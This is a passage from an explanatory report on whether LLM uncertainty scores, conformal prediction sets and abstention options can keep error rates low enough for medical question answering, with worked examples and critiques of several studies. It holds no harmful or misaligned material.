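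The correct label was always "contradiction", but the models chose it only 4% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Their repeated answers agreed 87% of the time. When asked directly whether such a dose was harmful, all the models except the small Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly at least 96% of the time. So a model may correctly identify a dose as harmful when asked directly and still fail to use that fact when it judges entailment.

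The 4% probably overstates the problem for semantic entropy. The task had only ten examples, and some models answered "neutral" because metformin is not known to protect the kidneys, which is a defensible reading. Deciding whether "10 mg weekly" and "10 mg daily" mean the same thing should also be easier than predicting a treatment's effect. A more direct test would give grouping models pairs of answers that differ only in the drug, the dose or how often the patient takes it, and count how many they wrongly merge.

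## What do the results imply for use where errors are costly?

The results support using uncertainty scores to decide which answers a person should check first. They give much less support for releasing the remaining answers unchecked, because even the answers rated most certain can include too many errors to meet a strict limit on error rates.

### From a score to a rule

In selective prediction, the system releases answers whose uncertainty is below a threshold and defers the rest to a person.

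Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a hospital has time to check 300 and releases the rest unchecked. If it picks the 300 at random, it will find about 60 errors, and about 140 of the 700 released answers (20%) will be wrong. If it checks the 300 least certain answers instead, and these include 120 errors, 80 of the released answers (11.4%) will be wrong. To reduce this to 5%, the 300 checked answers would have to include 165 of the 200 errors, leaving 35 among the released answers.

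Checking more answers does not always solve the problem. For example, the 500 most certain answers could all have the same score because ten samples agreed on each, even though 50 of them are wrong.

| Answers | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain (all with the same score) | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Next most certain | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Least certain | 300 | 120 | 40% |

With a threshold, the hospital has to release either all 500 of the most certain answers or none of them. Releasing all 500 gives an error rate of 10%, and adding answers from the less certain groups raises it, so the hospital can't get below 10% unless it releases nothing. AUROC doesn't show this minimum. If all the answers within each group have the same score, the AUROC is 0.70, but another score with the same AUROC might have no such minimum.

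The best threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a check. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a check

If an error costs five times as much as a check, only the least certain group is worth checking. Leaving one of its answers unchecked has an expected cost of 0.40 × 5 = 2 checks, compared with 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for the next group. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, even the most certain group is worth checking, since its expected cost is 0.10 × 20 = 2 checks. The hospital should then check every answer, and the score is useful only for deciding which to check first.

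### How often systems miss their error targets

When Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on BioASQ questions, the model got about half of them wrong. With token probability, semantic entropy or a semantic entropy probe, no threshold brought the error rate among released answers down to 15% unless the system released very few answers. Errors that a model repeats can produce such a floor on the error rate because entropy can't detect them.

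They also measured how closely a system meets an error target. They used about 150 marked questions to find the loosest threshold that kept the error rate among released answers at or below the target, then applied it to about 150 others. The target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap between the target and the actual error rate, for targets from 5% to 30%. For example, if targets of 5%, 15% and 30% led to actual error rates of 14%, 18% and 28%, the gaps would be 9, 3 and 2 percentage points, and the TCE would be 4.7 points.

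The table gives the TCE in percentage points for semantic entropy alone, then for semantic entropy combined with an accuracy probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 7.3 → 9.5 | 33.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 → 7.7 | 19.7 → 38.9 | 59.8 → 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 → 5.7 | 9.4 → 7.9 | 51.9 → 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 7.1 → 6.1 | 19.6 → 53.2 |

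Phillips and colleagues illustrate the probe's benefit with Ministral on BioASQ, but the gain for semantic entropy there was only one point. Adding the probe to semantic entropy worsened the average TCE across the four models, from 10.9 to 15.6 points on BioASQ and from 41.1 to 49.4 on MedicalQA. The probe helped token probability much more, lowering its average TCE on BioASQ from 27.8 to 15.8 points. A hospital that can't afford repeated sampling might therefore benefit from adding a probe to token probability, but the results don't show that a probe makes semantic entropy safer on medical questions.

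The MedicalQA figures are hard to interpret because a system that refuses to answer any question gets a high TCE. When a system released nothing, Phillips and colleagues used the model's overall error rate as the actual error rate. Gemma got about 83% of the MedicalQA questions wrong, and the average target was 17.5%, so a system that never released an answer would have a TCE of about 65 points. Six of the seven methods tested on Gemma had a TCE of 65.7, so they probably released nothing at any target. Such a system is useless but does not put patients at risk. TCE also scores an error rate five points below the target the same as one five points above it.

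### How many marked answers does an error limit require?

Choosing the loosest threshold that meets a target on 150 questions favors thresholds that did well by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this by calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. They accept a threshold only if the bound is no higher than the target. One version of the bound is

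bound = e/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of marked answers that the threshold would release, e is the number of errors among them, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the bound. If 10 of 200 released answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but with δ = 0.05 the bound is 13.7%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound of about 8.4%, which is still too high for a 5% limit.

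Checking a threshold requires enough marked answers, however good the uncertainty score is. With the exact bound, showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets a 5% error limit takes at least 59 released answers, even if none are wrong. A 1% limit takes at least 299. In the MedicalQA test by Phillips and colleagues, the models gave only about 26 to 35 right answers to the questions used to set the threshold, so no score could have met this standard for a 5% limit.

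Dong and Shinnou tested their method on general questions, using semantic entropy and seven open models. They randomly split the questions 100 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. The table gives results for four of the models on TriviaQA, using the exact bound and a 5% limit. The last two columns cover only the splits in which some threshold met the limit.

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Divisions with no acceptable threshold | Answers released | Errors among those |
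|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 5.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B made more errors than Qwen2.5 14B but could release more of its answers, so the quality of the uncertainty score matters as well as the model's accuracy. For Vicuna, the method nearly always reported that the error limit was unattainable. A hospital that got this result would know to choose another model or a better score. A threshold passed in only one division of the data, and the actual error rate there was above the limit, so the threshold had probably passed by luck.

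The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. The proof divides the accepted chance of failure among a fixed list of thresholds. The procedure Dong and Shinnou implemented allows the full chance of failure for each threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, so the proof does not strictly cover it. They also marked a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. An error limit applies only to errors the marking detects, and this kind of marking could miss a wrong dose.

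### Conformal prediction step by step

A system can use conformal prediction to give a doctor a set of possible answers, instead of releasing or deferring a single one. *Mind the Gap* tested this on clinical exam questions, with a target of including the correct answer in the set 90% of the time.

1. Take calibration questions with known answers. The researchers used 320 for each of six specialties.
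2. Ask the model each question 20 times. The question's score is 1 minus the share of samples that chose the correct option, so if 17 of the 20 samples are correct, the score is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
3. Find the score that 90% of the calibration questions do not exceed. This is the threshold.
4. Ask the model a new question 20 times, and calculate 1 minus the share of samples for every option.
5. Return every option whose result is at or below the threshold.

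With a threshold of 0.65, the set includes an option only if at least seven of the 20 samples chose it. If the samples split 11–7–2–0, the set includes the first two options. If they split 18–1–1–0, it includes only the first. If they split 6–6–4–4, the set is empty, even though the model is very uncertain. A hospital would have to treat an empty set as a reason to defer the question.

In theory, the procedure guarantees that

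P(the set includes the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. The guarantee applies to any model, however inaccurate or overconfident, because a poor model simply gets larger sets. But it assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which means that mixing them up and dividing them again at random would make no systematic difference. The assumption can fail if a hospital calibrates the system on exam questions and uses it on patients, or if its patients change over time. It can also fail if the developer updates the model after calibration.

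### Does the guarantee hold on clinical questions?

*Mind the Gap* tested three models with 70 billion parameters on about 870 questions. In the table, coverage is the share of sets that included the correct answer. "Most common answer" is the accuracy of the option that appeared most often in the 20 samples.

| Model | Coverage | Average options in the set | Most common answer | Lowest coverage in any specialty |
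|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% | 91.0% (gastroenterology) |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% | 86.2% (infectious diseases) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% | 83.3% (infectious diseases) |

Llama fell short of the 90% target overall and in every specialty. With this many questions, chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 4.5 points. The researchers attribute it to overconfidence and to poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't invalidate the guarantee, so the two groups of questions probably differed. Such a difference is more likely between exam questions and hospital cases than between two parts of the same question collection.

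The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. If a system covers 95% of cases in nine equally common specialties and 45% in a tenth, its average is 90%, but a doctor in the tenth specialty would get a set without the correct answer more than half the time. OpenBioLLM met the target overall but not in three of the six specialties. With 145 questions in each, even the shortfall in infectious diseases is only five or six questions and could be due to chance. A hospital could calibrate each specialty separately, but it would need cases with known answers from each one.

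A 90% target still allows one set in ten to leave out the correct answer. A stricter target may not produce useful sets, because errors that a model repeats limit conformal prediction as well as single-answer systems. None of the 20 samples gave the correct answer on 1.7% of the questions for DeepSeek, 3.8% for OpenBioLLM and 4.6% for Llama. If the calibration questions were similar, a 99% target would raise the threshold to 1, and every set would include all four options.

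This had already happened when *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on smaller models, with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the results on MedMCQA with an accepted error rate of 10%.

| Model | Average options in the set | Sets without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.57 | 14% |
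| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.00 | 13–20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.00 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.00 | 0% |

Ke and colleagues conclude that their method keeps errors within the chosen limit, but the error rates for both Llama models exceeded it. They describe the Qwen results as robust, but a set with all four options always contains the correct answer and doesn't help a doctor choose one. The figures for Llama 3.2 3B contradict each other, since sets that always include all four options can't miss the correct answer 13% to 20% of the time.

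On MedQA, Qwen2.5 3B's sets included all four options even with an accepted error rate of 50%. At 60%, the average set size fell to 0.91 options. This implies that the correct answer was missing from all 20 samples for 50% to 60% of the calibration questions.

### Can the model decide when to abstain?

A simpler approach is to add an answer option such as "I don't know". Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of questions on clinical reasoning. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and four GPT models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an abstention option, one without a key fact, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose which fact to remove.

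The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets. Adding an abstention option generally made the sets much larger, while removing the key fact had a smaller effect. The researchers conclude that an abstention option makes models more uncertain and safer. But the option may enlarge the sets for other reasons. A set can now include five options instead of four. Also, the original answer still counted as correct on most of the questions with a missing fact, so a model that sensibly abstained was marked wrong, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

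In a more direct test of the behavior, annotators reviewed 49 questions, each missing a fact, and judged whether a clinician would abstain. The table compares their judgments with the choices of a model from the Qwen family.

| Annotators' judgment | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 5 | 33 |
| Could answer | 2 | 9 |

The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where it should have. It also abstained on two of the 11 questions (18%) that a clinician could answer, although Machcha and colleagues say that it rarely abstained unnecessarily. It therefore chose when to abstain no better than chance, but it abstained only seven times in total, too few to measure this precisely.

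The prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it. A prompt that explained when to abstain might have worked better. In the study, larger models did not consistently abstain more appropriately, and solved examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Turning on extended reasoning in the Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain. Until better prompts have been shown to work, a hospital has more reason to rely on a threshold that it sets and tests itself.

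### Ordering human review

A score is useful for ordering human review if it ranks errors above correct answers more often than chance does. This is a much lower requirement than for releasing answers unchecked, because the score doesn't have to be a realistic probability or meet an error limit. In the example of 1,000 answers, checking the least certain 300 finds 120 errors, twice as many as checking 300 at random. Semantic entropy usually ranks medical answers well enough to give some benefit, as does token probability on multiple-choice questions.

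The main objection is that people may stop checking the answers that the system rates as certain. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. A doctor who reads them all without scores and notices 40% of the errors misses 120. With scores, she checks only the 300 least certain answers, finds all 120 errors among them, and misses the 80 errors in the other 700. The scores reduce the number of errors she misses, but they would increase it if she could catch more than 60% of the errors without them.

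The remaining errors, which the model repeats or rates as nearly certain, may also be harder to notice. A high confidence score could persuade a doctor to accept an answer she would otherwise have questioned. The risk is greatest on difficult cases, such as the MedXpertQA questions, where most unanimous answers were wrong.

How much doctors rely on displayed confidence is as important as the AUROC, but most of the comparisons measured only the scores. Zhou and colleagues' test with physicians was an exception, but it had no comparison group. *Mind the Gap* did not test how to present uncertainty to users. The researchers suggest that clinicians should assess the questions a system flags, to find out which signals show that a person needs to review the answer.

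A hospital can reduce the risk of misplaced trust by using the score only to set the order of review and not showing it beside the answer. If it can't review everything, it can check a random sample of the released answers. In the example, a hospital that checked a random 100 of the 700 released answers would find about 11 errors and learn that the true error rate was far above 5%. To find out whether the score helps overall, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without it, then count the errors each group misses, including errors in answers the system rated as certain.
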